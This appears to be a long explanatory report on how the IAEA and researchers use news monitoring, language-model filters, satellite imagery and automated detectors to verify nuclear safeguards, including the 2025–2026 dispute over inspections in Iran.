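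### From the newspaper to the analyst

A monitoring system can find only what appears in the sources it collects. If no newspaper or similar outlet reports an event, it will be missing from the databases "no matter how important it really is", the political scientist David Lazer told Northeastern University. Large international outlets are easy to include, but news of a new industrial site is more likely to appear in a provincial paper, perhaps in a language that few analysts read. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration*, by IAEA staff (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009), says that common search engines reached only a small fraction of the available information. The agency therefore paid for subscription databases and used regional collection centers that member states had helped to set up.

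A crawler then visits each source on a schedule, downloads new pages and separates the article text from menus and advertisements. It can miss pages behind paywalls, text inside pictures, and anything an editor deletes between visits. Articles also disappear later. For *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, Klimin (2026) tried in October 2026 to download 577,221 English-language pages that GDELT had processed between 2020 and 2025, and got 193,550 usable articles, about a third. For 2020 alone the share was 27 percent. Some of the missing articles were duplicates or too short to use, but many pages no longer loaded, so an analyst who saves only the link may have no evidence to show a few years later.

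Removing duplicates saves a lot of reading, because news agencies sell the same report to many outlets. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, Klimin used a method called SimHash, which reduces each article to a fingerprint of 64 ones and zeros, so that similar texts get similar fingerprints. Klimin treated two articles as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in three places or fewer. But a local paper may print an agency report about a building and add one sentence naming the village where it stands. The fingerprint barely changes, so the software may throw away the only version with the location. Grouping near copies is safer than deleting them, and it also preserves a record of who published first.

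Translation lets one set of filters work on every language. GDELT translates 65 languages into English as the news arrives, and by its own figures these make up 98.4 percent of its non-English material. But translation can get technical words wrong. The Russian word *obogashchenie* means both the enrichment of uranium and the concentration of ore at a mine, so a careless translation can make a report about an ore mill appear to describe an enrichment plant. Versions of one agency report in different languages also look like separate articles until they are translated, so the system has to check for duplicates again after translation.

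The filter removes most of the material. The simplest kind looks for keywords. "Enrichment" finds articles about uranium but also about schools and soil, and "centrifuge" finds many about medical laboratories. A more basic problem is that keyword searches depend on the exact terms being present, as Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A government hiding an enrichment plant is unlikely to use that term for it. The alternative is a classifier, a program that learns from examples which articles analysts found useful and scores each new one. The IAEA has prototyped classifiers for OSIS that predict relevance and assign documents to a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024) describe further work of this kind in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the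 Challenges*.

Next, the software extracts names and places. The same person's name may appear in a dozen spellings, so Europe Media Monitor compares each new name with those it has stored to check whether it is a variant, according to the Joint Research Centre. Places are harder because many towns share a name. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes how an older, rule-based program can mistake the word "central" for Davao, a city in the Philippines, because a standard list of place names includes it as an alternative name for the city. In the paper's comparison, a language model located places much more accurately. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* tested language models on the same task for safeguards, along with ways to correct their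 answers against authoritative maps.

Average errors can be misleading when a program assigns locations to texts. *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (2026) compared a program's locations for a sample of Kremlin speeches with locations assigned by hand. The median error was only 0.5 km, but the mean was about 220 km because the program placed a few speeches in entirely the wrong part of the world. About 72 percent of the locations were within 5 km of the right place, so a satellite image 13 km wide, centered on the program's coordinates, would usually have included it. For translated speeches from the foreign ministry, only 34 percent were within 5 km. Some articles get no location, and Europe Media Monitor's map layer leaves them out.

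The system then groups articles about the same event into a story. Skopik and Akhras describe this step in Taranis AI, a tool for cybersecurity news, where it means analysts don't have to combine repeated reports themselves. Grouping can mistakenly merge two events at the same plant, so the newer one may look like old news.

The next step is to rank the stories. Many news services do this by counting how many outlets have carried each one, which makes sense for earthquakes but is a poor guide to secret facilities. The Iranian report that helped Pabian identify the waste store near Anarak was a single item, so a system that waited for a second outlet before raising an alert would probably have missed it.

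Alerts send people the top-ranked stories. In 2009 the IAEA's safeguards staff received a daily email of highlights, while individual specialists got items on their own subjects. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it was expanding its continuous monitoring alerts and had made progress in using machine learning to collect and process information. People stop reading alerts if most of them are useless, so sending more does not always help.

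The analyst's first job is to find the original report and ask how its author could have known. Pabian and colleagues then recommend searching the area on several online maps, reading the labels users have added, and looking for ground photographs, before searching the news again for any new names. At Anarak, this turned up the waste store and, nearby, a small new ore-processing plant beside a recently reactivated mine that contains copper, nickel, cobalt, arsenic and uranium. Neither the plant nor the mine was in the news report, and it is still unclear from the images which metal the plant was built to extract.

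### How loose the filter should be

Suppose a system collects 500,000 pages in a day, has 200,000 articles left after removing duplicates, and 20 of those contain something useful about undeclared nuclear activity. The narrow filter below accepts only articles that mention both uranium enrichment and construction. The medium filter accepts any term from the nuclear fuel cycle, and the loose one also accepts reports of unexplained or heavily guarded industrial sites. The numbers are invented but show a typical pattern.

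| Filter | Articles kept | Useful articles kept | Precision | Recall | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 8 | 16% | 40% | 25 minutes |
| Medium | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 75% | 5 hours |
| Loose | 6,000 | 19 | 0.3% | 95% | 50 hours |

Going from the narrow filter to the medium one takes about 40 minutes of reading for each extra useful article. Going from medium to loose takes more than 11 hours for each. Few organizations would spend that much time, although the four articles that only the loose filter finds may well be the most valuable, because they don't use the expected words.

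A language model can read all the articles the loose filter keeps and discard most of the useless ones. Suppose it rejects 95 percent of the useless articles and keeps 18 of the 19 useful ones. The analyst then has about 317 articles to read, which takes a little over two and a half hours, and recall is 90 percent. Both reading time and recall are better than with the medium filter.

Language models can filter news well when the topic is clear. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026), a study of German news about landslides, measured a model's precision at 86.5 percent and its recall at 97.3 percent. Of the 40 articles counted as wrongly accepted, only five were actually irrelevant. But useful articles are far rarer in the example above, so to match those figures a model would have to wrongly accept no more than about three of the 199,980 useless ones. News about a landslide is also easier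 to recognize than news about a building whose owner is lying about its purpose.

It is very difficult to find out what a filter has missed. The medium filter rejects 199,400 articles, and five of them are useful. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the rejects at random would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of finding any of the five. A better test is to insert old articles that are known to matter and count how many get through. Pabian and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the dependability of open-source analysis for finding undeclared nuclear activity was still unknown, partly because nobody knows how much of what could be searched has been searched.

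### Testing machine-coded events

The best-known test of automated event data, by Wang, Kennedy and colleagues in *Science* (2016), examined how well several databases recorded protests. GDELT and ICEWS, a system that the arms company Lockheed Martin maintained, were both fully automated. If both had recorded protests accurately, their daily counts should have risen and fallen together, but across Latin America their average correlation was only 0.317, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Each agreed even less with a database that people coded by hand.

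The researchers then followed GDELT's links back to the articles. Of 344,481 protest records with a working link, only 21 percent referred to a real protest after the researchers removed duplicates, old events and misclassified articles. ICEWS did much better. About 80 percent of its records that passed a keyword filter described protests, but it also contained duplicates. One cause of these errors was that both systems coded sentences in isolation, so an article recalling last year's protest could generate a new record. Wang and colleagues also warned that GDELT kept adding sources, which made it hard to know whether a sudden rise in records came from more events or more sources.

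Agreement improved when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day. Such databases are therefore better at showing that a country is in turmoil than at establishing that one small event took place, which is what safeguards analysts mostly need. GDELT has changed since 2016, but Klimin cites a more recent assessment that put its accuracy at about 55 percent across the main fields, with about 20 percent of the records redundant. GDELT has never released the software that produces its index. When Klimin built an open version from the published documentation, its output matched GDELT's moderately well for people and places but hardly at all for quotations. The comparison doesn't show which program was right, but it suggests how much the output depends on choices that users cannot inspect.

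Recent work replaces the old dictionaries with language models. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on news reports, asking what one party had done to another. Closely related events can need different codes. For example, a prisoner's announcement of a hunger strike should be coded as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and his ending it after negotiations as a concession. The models' F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.457 over the 15 categories when they were given only the category names, and 0.633 when they were given definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

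He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the instructions without changing their wording, and 21 percent of the answers changed. A human coder that inconsistent would need retraining. An older system with hand-written rules also scored higher, at 0.824. But all four models were small and old by the standards of 2026, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

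Small models can improve a great deal with training. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested models on reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. General-purpose models classified 62 to 79 percent of the events correctly, compared with 94 to 97 percent for two models that the researchers had trained on more than 81,000 African conflict events. Adding phrases that made one side sound illegitimate changed as many as two-thirds of the general-purpose models' answers in one test on Cameroon, but it hardly affected the trained models. This matters for treaty monitoring because much of the relevant news comes from governments, which choose their words to influence readers.

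Language models also make mistakes with numbers. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) had a GPT model extract details of attacks in Colombia from 514 articles. The model misidentified the attackers in 3.5 percent of the articles and got the number of victims wrong in 10.3 percent, usually because an article mentioned several groups of victims. The researchers had already removed articles covering several attacks, which gave the model the most trouble. A nuclear analyst using a model would face the same difficulty with an article that gives the capacities of three plants in one paragraph.

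### Papers, patents, purchases and photographs

News is good at revealing plans, ceremonies and accidents. Other sources reveal different things, and some of them are harder to fake.

Scientific papers show what a country's researchers know how to do, what equipment they have and whom they work with. The IAEA's International Nuclear Information System holds nearly five million reports, articles and other items, according to the IAEA's *Major Nuclear Repository Adopts New Fully Searchable Digital Platform*. If a country had declared no research on separating plutonium but its scientists published a series of papers on it, the IAEA would have good reason to ask questions. Patents can give similar information about manufacturing, though they usually appear long after the work, and the inventions they describe may never have been built.

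A state can stop its scientists from publishing, but a sudden absence of papers is also informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. A lack of papers is weaker evidence when the work was unlikely to produce any. Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, note that industrial staff working with well-known processes have little reason to publish.

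Tenders, which are public invitations to bid for a contract, can reveal what an organization plans to build, with dimensions, delivery dates and sometimes an address. They are most useful before construction starts, when there is nothing for a satellite to photograph. Job advertisements show which skills an employer needs and where. An advertisement for specialists in remote handling of radioactive material, in a town with no declared nuclear facility, would deserve a closer look, although a hospital that makes medical isotopes might need the same people. A secret program can avoid detection through either source by buying through a front company and recruiting privately.

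Trade records can reveal imports of special steel, vacuum pumps or other equipment. Analysts can compare what one country reports exporting with what its trading partner reports importing, since a government can falsify only its own figures. But customs categories are broad, and most of the goods have innocent uses. Renda and colleagues list other ways to avoid detection, such as splitting purchases among several suppliers, using intermediaries or making the equipment domestically.

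State media photographs sometimes show the inside of a building, which satellite images cannot. One example is the pictures of Kim Jong Un among the centrifuges at Yongbyon. Analysts can count machines, read labels and match windows or columns to the building's exterior. But the state chooses the room, the angle and the date, and may arrange the equipment for the camera. Such pictures are therefore better evidence that a capability exists than of its full extent.

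The value of all these sources depends on the kind of cheating. Renda and colleagues expect them to contribute little to detecting the diversion of declared material, because inspectors already have much better information about that material. The sources are more useful for finding secret plants and imports, but they may also be least reliable there, since a state with something to hide has the strongest reason to suppress or distort them.

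### When the news is wrong

Repetition is probably the most common way news misleads. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a rumored nuclear site exists, and that a report of it is five times as likely to appear if the site exists as if it does not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and raise the probability to about 56 percent. If two of the reports copy the third, the odds rise only fivefold, and the probability is about 5 percent. The articles may look much the same in both cases. When a claim returns to its source as apparent confirmation, analysts call it circular reporting. An official might, for instance, cite a newspaper whose own source was that official's department.

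Software can remove duplicate articles only if their wording is similar. If a journalist rewrites a report and drops the attribution, someone has to trace the claim back to whoever first made it. Two articles that share an unusual mistake, such as the same misspelling of a village's name, very likely have a common origin.

Planted stories are harder to deal with because they may have a plausible source. A government might invent a facility to embarrass a rival, or publish a cover story about a real one. Forged documents can serve the same purpose. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that papers describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Checks of this kind need little technology, but a more careful forgery could pass them. Parada and colleagues say the agency's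 vetting of outside information includes "google searches and common sense", a phrase from a book by its former director general Mohamed ElBaradei.

Censorship makes an absence of news hard to interpret. In a country with a free local press, a large new industrial site normally draws complaints about traffic, so a complete absence of news is weak evidence that no such site exists. In North Korea, it isn't evidence either way. Differences in the number of articles from two countries therefore mostly reflect differences in their press, and a system that ranks countries by volume of suspicious news will rank the more open ones highest.

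Machine-written news makes false reports easier to produce, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In 2026 the automated site gentic.news published *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, which attributes the count to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's report on tracking such sites contains no such count. The article is labeled "AI-Generated" and "Single Source", but also describes its one source as verified. It gives a total capacity of more than 48 gigawatts and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts for the largest site. Even if all 37 sites were that large, the total would be only 44.4 gigawatts, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The article otherwise looks quite convincing, and its breakdown by country and company adds up. A filter for data center news would almost certainly accept it, and if ten other automated sites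 rewrote it, a system that ranks stories by the number of outlets would rank it higher.

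## How the IAEA uses imagery and open sources, with and without inspectors

A research group that finds a suspicious building can do little more than publish its findings, whereas the IAEA can ask the government what the building is for and, in many countries, send someone to look. The agency therefore uses satellite images and news mainly to decide what to ask and where to go. This works only if the state answers and lets inspectors in. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, so its case shows how much the agency can learn mostly from images.

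### From declaration to conclusion

The IAEA routinely carries out state evaluations, in which its staff consider everything they know about a country together instead of judging each plant separately. They produced the first state evaluation report in 1995, according to an IAEA brochure (2015).

An evaluation starts with the state's declaration. The state reports how much nuclear material each facility holds, provides the facility's design, and gives notice before shipping material abroad. A state with an Additional Protocol also describes its mines, its fuel-cycle research and every building on its nuclear sites. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, states provide the great majority of the information the agency uses. In 2014, states' reports contained almost a million accounting entries.

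Inspectors then bring back measurements, samples and camera recordings. Analysts add commercial satellite images, along with news, scientific papers and trade data from OSIS, the agency's open-source information system. Other governments sometimes volunteer information, including intelligence.

The staff then check whether the declaration is internally consistent, for example whether one plant's shipments match another's receipts, and whether it fits the other information. An analyst might compare the state's map of a nuclear site with a recent satellite image and find a building that is not on the map. A newspaper might report that a company has won a contract to build a uranium mill in a province where the state has declared none.

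A discrepancy like this seldom proves anything. The extra building could be a canteen left off the map by mistake, and the newspaper could be wrong. The agency therefore asks the state for an explanation and, if the answer is not good enough, requests access. Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors can make a visit called complementary access, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They made 78 such visits in 2014.

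Once inside, inspectors can see whether the equipment matches the declared purpose. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up uranium particles too small to see, and a laboratory can measure how enriched the particles are. Satellites cannot provide this kind of evidence, so an image alone normally leads the IAEA to ask questions rather than reach a finding.

The agency draws its conclusions once a year. For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, it may conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It first drew this "broader conclusion" in 1999. For a state without a protocol, the conclusion normally covers only declared material. If the agency could not do the necessary checks, it reports that it cannot draw a conclusion.

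### Working out the routes to a bomb

Comparing documents with images can reveal contradictions, but the IAEA also needs to decide where to look, and it uses acquisition path analysis to do so. Analysts list the technically plausible sequences of steps a state could take to obtain material for a weapon, given its mines, plants and expertise. They estimate how long each sequence would take, but do not judge whether the government wants a weapon.

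The IAEA draws on a reference work called the physical model, which experts compiled for the agency in the 1990s. It describes the known processes for each step from mining uranium to producing weapon material, and lists the equipment, materials, emissions and buildings that indicate each process. The experts graded each indicator as strong, medium or weak. A cooling unit, for example, would be a weak indicator of enrichment.

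The illustration below uses the IAEA's example of a state that takes uranium from a declared plant and turns it into plutonium. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Place | Most likely to reveal it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium | Declared plant | Accounts and measurements | 40% |
| Shape it into targets | Secret workshop | Purchases or a tip-off | 10% |
| Irradiate the targets | Declared reactor | Inspections and cameras | 50% |
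| Extract the plutonium | Secret laboratory | Images of construction, scientific papers | 10% |

The state escapes detection only if every step goes undetected. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 24 percent, so the agency has a 76 percent chance of catching the scheme. If another state mined, converted and enriched uranium entirely at secret sites, with a 10 percent chance of detection at each of the three steps, the agency's chance would fall to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent.

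If better images and news monitoring raised the chance of detection at every secret site from 10 to 20 percent, the agency's overall chance would rise from 76 to 81 percent in the first case and from 27 to 49 percent in the second. Images and open sources therefore help most against a state that could build a bomb without touching its declared material. These figures are rough because the chances are probably not independent.

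The agency uses the analysis to set targets for how often and how thoroughly to check each step. For highly enriched uranium at declared sites, it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. Targets for undeclared material are harder to set because inspectors cannot visit unknown sites every month. The American and Russian experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative wanted measurable targets for how often and how intensively the agency checks a state, and they wanted the targets for undeclared activities to be clearly described.

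### The imagery section

The IAEA could use satellite images without a new treaty. At the end of 1993, after the discoveries in Iraq and the doubts about North Korea, it began a program to strengthen safeguards. It divided the proposed measures into those it could take under existing agreements and those that required more authority. Satellite imagery and environmental sampling were in the first group. Access to other buildings on a nuclear site was in the second, and the Additional Protocol now provides for it. The agency can therefore buy images of any part of a country, but it may have no right to enter the places they show.

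In 2016 the IAEA's imagery analysts worked in the State Infrastructure Analysis Section, part of a safeguards department that had about 850 people in 2015. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) lists four routine uses of satellite images: checking what states have declared, planning inspections, monitoring known sites, and identifying possible undeclared activities. The analysts also use the images to draw site plans that record every structure.

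The agency analyzed more than 400 satellite images in 2014, fewer than one for every three of the about 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards that year. It could get images faster in an emergency. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it acquired 157 images of Japan in less than twelve weeks, 130 of them donated. The number of images it analyzes each year is probably well above 400 now, since images have become cheaper and more frequent and inspectors have lost access to more sites.

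North Korea is the longest-running case of monitoring without inspectors. The IAEA uses satellite images to follow activity at Yongbyon and to keep its plan for the inspectors' return up to date.

### The dispute over outside information

The most contested part of state evaluation is the use of information from other governments. The IAEA's statute encourages members to pass on whatever they think would help, but a few states with large intelligence services have much more to offer than the rest. In 1993, for example, the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite photographs, and North Korea refused.

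Russia has been the most prominent critic of the practice. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the debate in Vienna began when Russia and other states raised questions about evaluating a country as a whole. Critics object that a government can steer the agency toward a rival with forgeries or carefully selected true information. They also worry that a separate approach for each country leaves room for subjective judgments. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said in 2019 that safeguards must remain "unbiased and depoliticised".

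The IAEA replies that third parties supply "a very small part" of its information. Its staff validate each item, check it against other evidence and raise it with the state concerned. The American and Russian experts accepted that the agency does not take such material at face value. They thought it may use outside information to plan its work but must base its conclusions on its own safeguards activities. Some wanted a standard procedure for receiving outside information and a better explanation of how the agency uses it.

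The agency's reply is more convincing about forgery than about selective reporting. The IAEA did expose the forged letters about uranium from Niger. But if several governments send it accurate reports about one country and nobody sends any about that country's neighbor, every report will pass the checks and the first country will still face more questions. Corroboration can also mislead if two governments have unknowingly relied on the same informant.

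Refusing all outside information would probably be worse. The agency would lose leads such as the 2002 disclosure of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and would again depend heavily on states' own declarations, as it did in Iraq before 1991. Commercial images reduce the problem somewhat, because the accused state can buy the same image and dispute the analysis. But a rival's tip may still have determined where the agency looked.

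### Iran from the June 2025 strikes to the latest Board meeting

Iran had already restricted the IAEA's work before its nuclear sites were bombed. In February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new facilities. The agency also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the IAEA director general's report of February 27, covers these restrictions and events from June 2025 to that date.

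On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran first. The United States joined the bombing on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

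Inspectors then regained some access. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for the remaining sites, but Iran canceled that agreement in November after the Board demanded more information. By late February 2026 inspectors had been to 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not affected, and the thirteenth was a power plant in early construction with no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

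On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all inspections there. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr, in early June and again in mid-September. In June Rafael Grossi, the director general, predicted that the agency would inspect the bombed enrichment sites under a framework deal that the United States and Iran had signed, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Iran denied agreeing to these inspections, and they had not taken place by November.

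On September 9 the Board reported Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The resolution passed with 23 votes, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that many saw it as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. The fighting continued that week, when the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

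When the Board met again in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason was keeping inspectors away (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The condition of the sites may not prevent inspections, but that does not answer Iran's complaint that the United States is still threatening to bomb them.

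### What the images showed

Satellites were most useful to the agency in the first days of the 2026 war. In a statement published by the IAEA (2026), Grossi told the Board on March 2 that he had no indication of any strike on a nuclear facility and that Iran's nuclear regulator was not responding. The next day, the agency's analysts used a commercial satellite image to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. This and most of the other observations below come from Grossi's June 4 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026).

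| Site | Seen in commercial images | Not established by the images |
|---|---|---|
| Isfahan tunnels | Regular vehicle traffic around an entrance, reported in February 2026 | What the vehicles carried and what remained inside |
| Natanz and Fordow | Activity after the 2025 strikes; in March 2026, damaged entrance buildings at Natanz | The purpose of the activity and the condition of the underground halls |
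| Bushehr | A damaged structure about 350 m from the reactor | The condition of the plant's interior and its nuclear material |
| Khondab | Severe damage to the heavy water plant | Whether any work on heavy water continued elsewhere |

Attack damage is relatively easy to assess because it is outdoors and analysts can compare images from before and after. Iran also reported many of the attacks, so the IAEA could check those reports against the images. Inspectors later went inside the Bushehr plant.

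The traffic at Isfahan was harder to interpret. The agency had good reason to worry about the vehicles, because it knew that Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium in that tunnel complex. But clearing rubble, reinforcing an entrance and removing uranium would all have required vehicles. On February 6, 2026, the agency told Iran what it had seen and asked to verify the material in the tunnels. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances. The agency was right to use the image as grounds for requesting access, but it could not verify the material without Iran's consent.

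In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, identified the Pickaxe Mountain tunnel complex as a potential site for rebuilding Iran's centrifuge program, because Iran had linked the complex to its enrichment work and activity there was continuing. Images of the tunnel entrances can justify watching the site closely, but they cannot show whether it contains centrifuges.

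### The missing record of the uranium

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for June 13, 2025, was 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this more highly enriched material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' past operation. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so the 440.9 kg amounted to about ten and a half such quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* similarly reports that it was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

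As uranium hexafluoride, this material weighs about 650 kg and would take up roughly 130 liters in solid form, less than a bathtub holds. For safety, operators divide such material among many small cylinders, but a single truck could probably carry all of them. An image might show a truck at a tunnel entrance but not whether the cylinders were inside it. Iran could also have moved them between two satellite passes, or before the bombing. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

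Inspectors normally avoid this uncertainty by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is. They measure the material, close the container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and often leave a camera running. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can usually rely on the earlier measurement. In 2014 the agency applied more than 23,000 seals worldwide. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for the declared material at the bombed sites (IAEA 2026).

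Renewed access would not fully restore the record of Iran's enriched uranium. Suppose inspectors returned and found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Iran might say that it was under the rubble or that an explosion had scattered it, and inspectors might be unable to disprove this. Satellite images could help them decide where to dig but could not replace the missing measurements.

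Dawn reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived. It says the Isfahan tunnels apparently escaped destruction, while the Institute for Science and International Security describes the complex as heavily damaged. Both may be right, since bombs can wreck tunnel entrances and leave the chambers behind them intact. In March Grossi said the agency believed that a significant share of the material was in the tunnels. But in its February and June reports, the agency said it could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

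Because of the lost record, the agency could not draw a conclusion about Iran's previously declared nuclear material in its annual evaluation for 2025, as the Board noted in a resolution on June 10, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency had not found that Iran had diverted the uranium to weapons, but it could not rule that out. It still had satellite images and occasional access to Bushehr, so The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* went too far in describing it as "completely blind" after Grossi addressed the Board in September. But neither the images nor the access could show what had happened to the uranium.

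### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

Iran declared a uranium enrichment plant the day before the 2025 war, but the IAEA wrote in its report of November 13, 2026, that it did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes, or whether it contains nuclear material", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. The case is unusual because satellite analysts usually search for sites that a state has not declared.

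Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, and the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Iran had intended to put it there. That is plausible, but an image of a tunnel entrance does not show which chamber holds the plant or whether Iran had installed centrifuges before the bombing. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks. The agency could not confirm this because it did not know which part of the complex to examine for damage.

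Iran refuses to let inspectors in partly because of the danger of further attacks. In November it told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under American threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and said the agency must keep its information confidential. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

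The fear of leaks has some basis, because an accurate map of where Iran keeps its uranium would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it. But inspectors cannot verify the uranium without learning where it is. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot legally make safeguards conditional on the removal of threats. It has still encouraged Iran to start with "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

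Inspectors could take one such step without entering a tunnel. They normally examine a new plant's design before visiting it, and in February 2026 the agency offered to do this at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. The plans could show how many centrifuges the plant was meant to hold and give inspectors something to check when they eventually got inside. In November the agency reported that Iran was still withholding the plans.

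## Searching large areas automatically

The IAEA knows which tunnels to photograph at Isfahan. But to find a plant that no government has declared and no newspaper has mentioned, analysts would have to search a whole country, which is too big to search in detail by eye. In *Detection via Persistence*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019) estimated that a skilled analyst may be able to search only 100 to 250 square kilometers a day. At that rate, one analyst working 250 days a year would need 16 to 40 years to cover a million square kilometers once.

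Watching a known site is a much smaller job than searching a large area, and an analyst can usually do it without automation. Software helps when images arrive very often. In an earlier paper, also called *Detection via Persistence*, Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues collected fewer than 50 images of an industrial plant under construction. They could see thousands of changes in the images and analyzed only a fraction of them. But many of the changes were things like moving vehicles, and an analyst could have ignored those and still seen that the plant was being built.

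The IAEA acquires enough satellite images to watch many known sites, but not enough to search for unknown ones. It acquired 1,768 images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017, according to Parada and colleagues. If each image covered a square 13 km wide, they would add up to about 300,000 square kilometers, less than a third of Egypt's area.

### How a detector is trained and run

Automated search relies on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used them to look for air defense missile bases in about 90,000 square kilometers of southeast China, an area with 16 known bases. The networks are now old, but the study explains each step unusually clearly and tests the method on a real search area.

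The researchers began with labeled images, which someone has marked as showing the target or not. They had 101 pictures of missile bases elsewhere in China and 404 of the ground 5 km north, south, east and west of those bases. They rotated, shifted and otherwise altered the pictures to make thousands of versions of each. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until pictures of bases score close to 1 and the others close to 0.

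To search the area, software cut the satellite images into about 19.7 million tiles, each 299 m wide. The tiles overlapped heavily, so that a base on the edge of one would be near the middle of another. The network scored every tile, and 2,079 scored above the threshold of 0.9. Because neighboring tiles often show the same place, the software merged the high-scoring tiles into 354 locations and ranked them for an analyst to review.

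The 354 locations included all 16 bases, but the other 338, about 95 percent, were false alarms. On test pictures, the same network had recognized 99 percent of the bases and wrongly flagged only about 0.25 percent of the pictures without bases. Most of its flags in the real search were still wrong because the area contained so much ground without bases.

Even a list of mostly wrong flags can save a lot of time. In the team's previous study, reviewers checked about 2,100 flags in 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a purely visual search. That implies a visual search of the whole area would have taken about 57 hours, far less than Sandia's estimate would suggest. This is probably because a missile base is big and distinctive enough to recognize at a glance.

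To reduce the false alarms, Cannaday and colleagues trained more networks to recognize the things a base contains, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. They ran these on sharper images of the 354 locations, and another small network combined the results. The best version that found all 16 bases flagged 55 locations, which raised precision from 4.5 to 29 percent. A stricter version flagged 26 locations but missed one base.

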